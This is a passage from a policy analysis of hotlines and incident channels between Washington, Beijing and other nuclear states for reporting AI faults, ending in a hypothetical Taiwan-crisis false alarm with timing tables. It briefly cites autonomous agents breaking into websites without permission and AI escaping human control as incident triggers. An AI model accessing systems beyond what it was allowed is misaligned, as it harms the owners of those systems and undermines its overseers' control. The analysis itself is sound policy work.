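Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger is easier to apply quickly, because engineers can establish that an agent broke in long before anyone knows what damage it did, but it would also produce many more notices.

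Triolo thinks each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it can't pass on information it doesn't have. A military warning system partly avoids this problem because the government operates it. But a company may be the first to find a dangerous flaw in a model that a warning centre also uses. If the company has no duty to report the flaw, the centre might not hear of it until the model fails.

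Triolo would give the channel some dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. That seems right for incidents like the Hugging Face one. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that if an incident affects nuclear command systems, communication should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. Her rule is sensible, but technical staff can follow it only if they recognise such an incident and know whom to call.

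Ordinary traffic could make that harder. Suppose the channel carries 50 notices a year about break-ins and similar trouble, and one about a warning system every five years, or 250 ordinary notices for each nuclear one. If the staff mistake 2% of the ordinary notices for nuclear emergencies, they will wake the leadership for five false alarms for each real emergency. A separate message type that only warning officers can send would remove most of these errors.

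Some analysts put more weight on regular meetings than on a hotline. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that draws on the two militaries' long-running talks about encounters at sea. They infer from the record that Washington and Beijing can keep such talks going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, take a similar view in *Before the first AI crisis*, whose full title adds that the two capitals "need a habit of talking". In an earlier article, *Ahead of Beijing*, Kelly and Beall describe unofficial groundwork in Shanghai and Beijing, where they tested frameworks and looked for common ground on AI that escapes human control.

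Regular meetings would let each side explain its forms, practise with them and learn who is on the other end, which would be very useful given China's record of not answering. They would not deliver a warning in ten minutes. Global Times reports that the maritime talks were held in Hawaii in May and in Shanghai in November, while the two countries were quarrelling over computer chips. That supports Godek and Elmgren's case, although that dispute is a much milder test than a blockade.

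### What the doubters expect

Chris McGuire, a former official at the National Security Council, said at a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He thinks the dialogue could build some confidence, but that cooperation is complicated because the United States leads in AI and China is near enough to think it can catch up. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI. The two governments agreed on a dialogue within days and on a channel four months later, so he was too pessimistic about whether they would talk, though the talks may still settle little.

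In ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, an American diplomat recalls that earlier talks turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. This risk is greater for a channel overseen by the trade negotiators. Beijing could easily suspend the AI channel to protest new chip controls, just as it cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Triolo is more hopeful that the channel could stay useful in tense periods, but he thinks its survival depends on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. Notices that report a fault's effect but not its cause would help protect that information.

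### A link for several states at once

With a multilateral link, one message could give every government that needs it the same account at the same time. The link could also connect the 28 pairs of nuclear-armed states that have no dedicated hotline.

Governments already run a multilateral notice system for missile launches. Under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement of 2002, more than 140 countries have agreed to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets in advance, and Austria passes the announcements on. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and India belong to it, but China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not. An AI fault notice sent through this system would therefore miss some of the governments most likely to need it, including China and Pakistan.

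Getting everyone to join is the main obstacle. If each state had an independent 80% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all would accept it would be 64% for two states, 51% for three, and only 13% for all nine nuclear-armed states. The 80% figure is invented, and real decisions are not independent, since Pakistan would watch what India did. Even so, it seems better to start with three members and let others join later.

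The United States, China and Russia would be the obvious three countries to share equipment. Their leaders held their first joint summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese envoy warns US-Korea alliance shouldn't become 'tool' against China* (2026). Xi proposed a three-way crisis mechanism there, but the leaders set no timetable. Putin said afterwards that all three broadly agreed that they needed to pay attention to some uses of AI to prevent security threats, iDNES.cz reported. This is a weak basis for shared equipment, though it is more than the three had a year earlier.

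China and the United States disagree about who should govern AI. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman says the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, with talks between Beijing and Washington alongside it. VOA quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Officials who want a three-way link would probably do better to present it as military equipment than as AI governance, and to keep the UN's name off it.

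Unlike a bilateral line, a shared link can also alarm states that had noticed nothing, if a government uses it to tell eight others about a fault in its warning system. CATALINK's design helps by letting the sender choose the recipients, but choosing takes judgement and time. A state that later learns that only its rivals were notified may be suspicious about why it was left out.

### How the options compare

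| | AI faults added to existing lines | Separate AI incident channel | Multilateral link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes between Washington and Moscow; with Beijing, depends on someone picking up | Unknown; slow if technical staff have to find the right military office | About ten minutes at best, on CATALINK's own estimate |
| Coverage | Good for nuclear faults, poor for civilian AI; most pairs of states have no line | Good for civilian AI, undecided for nuclear faults; one pair only | Potentially every pair, but only among states that join |
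| Staffing | Watch officers already at work in Washington and Moscow; none named in Beijing | New technical staff, some of whom would need access to military secrets | Leaders' aides, plus an organisation to run the network |
| Political cost | Low with Russia, where a joint statement might do; higher with China | Moderate, and the two leaders have already paid part of it | High, because rivals must share equipment and agree on members |
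| Risk of confusion | Low if the notice has its own form | High until the governments decide which faults go where | Low for the text itself, higher if the older lines carry a different version |

The proposals give the least attention to the risk of confusion, which grows with every new line. If the military memorandum creates another contact point, an American officer with a warning for Beijing will have to choose between the leaders' line, the defence line, the new contact point and the AI channel, and the officer who receives the warning will have to interpret that choice. If a notice about bombers arrives on the AI channel but not on the defence line, Chinese officers may reasonably wonder why the American military hasn't sent the same notice. They may suspect a forgery or think that Washington regards the matter as minor.

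Two lines can also be safer than one if they carry identical text, since an attacker would then have to forge the message on both. Governments get this benefit only if they decide in advance which line to use first and send an exact copy over the second.

### A false alarm during a Taiwan crisis

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war, and should "do this homework" before that happens. The following scenario is invented, but its delays are close to those in earlier cases.

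In a hypothetical crisis, Chinese ships are blockading Taiwan, and China and the United States have put forces on alert. An American model that merges satellite data misclassifies sunlight on high clouds as missiles rising from the South China Sea. American officers doubt the display after one minute and reject it after six. By then, bomber crews on Guam have started their engines. Chinese commanders detect this, and at minute 30 they will decide whether to move their mobile nuclear missiles out of their bases. If they do, American satellites will detect it, and the next American warning will be of real missile movements.

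The table gives rough times in minutes after the false display. The first column assumes that the two countries have added a text terminal to the defence line, with duty officers and an agreed form. The second assumes that civilian technical staff run the AI channel and have no instructions for handling a nuclear notice. The third assumes that CATALINK has been built and that China has joined.

| Step | Adapted defence line | AI incident channel | Multilateral link |
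|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody starts on the message | 1 | 11, after warning officers brief the channel's staff | 10, when the President can leave the conference call |
| The message reaches Beijing | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Chinese commanders read it | 13, in time | 38, too late | 25, in time |

The adapted line is fastest because duty officers send a prepared notice. Its ten minutes for translation and delivery are within the range recorded in 1967. It fails if the improvements are never made, because today's telephone requires a Chinese official to pick up during a confrontation over Taiwan, and Chinese officials have declined to do so in milder disputes. The line also doesn't reach Moscow, so the Americans would have to send the Russians a copy through the risk reduction centre, which is easy if both notices use the same text.

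Most of the delay in the AI channel comes at two points where one group has to hand the message to another. In Washington, the channel's staff may not be cleared to know that the faulty component exists, so the warning officers have to find someone who is. In Beijing, engineers who expected to hear about hacked websites receive a notice about bombers, and the table allots 15 minutes for them to find a military office that will take it. Both groups may miss the deadline even if they work quickly and competently.

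A message over the multilateral link would meet the deadline with five minutes to spare and would reach Moscow at the same time. But the link depends on a president who is busy with the warning conference, and on Chinese aides who have switched on their terminal. The states that need the link may also never agree to build it.

The result changes if the fault is on the Chinese side. Suppose a Chinese model flags a missile from a submarine in the Pacific, and Chinese officers doubt the warning. If the missile would land in ten minutes, none of these channels can get their leader an answer before it is too late to launch. If the warning is vaguer, or Chinese leaders have decided not to launch on this kind of warning, they have time to ask. An American answer over the defence line would cover only American submarines, but China could also ask Britain and France over a multilateral link.

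The two governments could remove most of the AI channel's delay without new equipment, because it comes from the missing instructions. They could let warning officers send a prepared notice directly, and require the channel's staff to forward any notice about a warning or command system to military duty officers before trying to assess it. China would first have to name those duty officers. On the same guesses, the notice would reach Beijing at minute 3, the staff would forward it by minute 4, and Chinese commanders would read it by minute 14.
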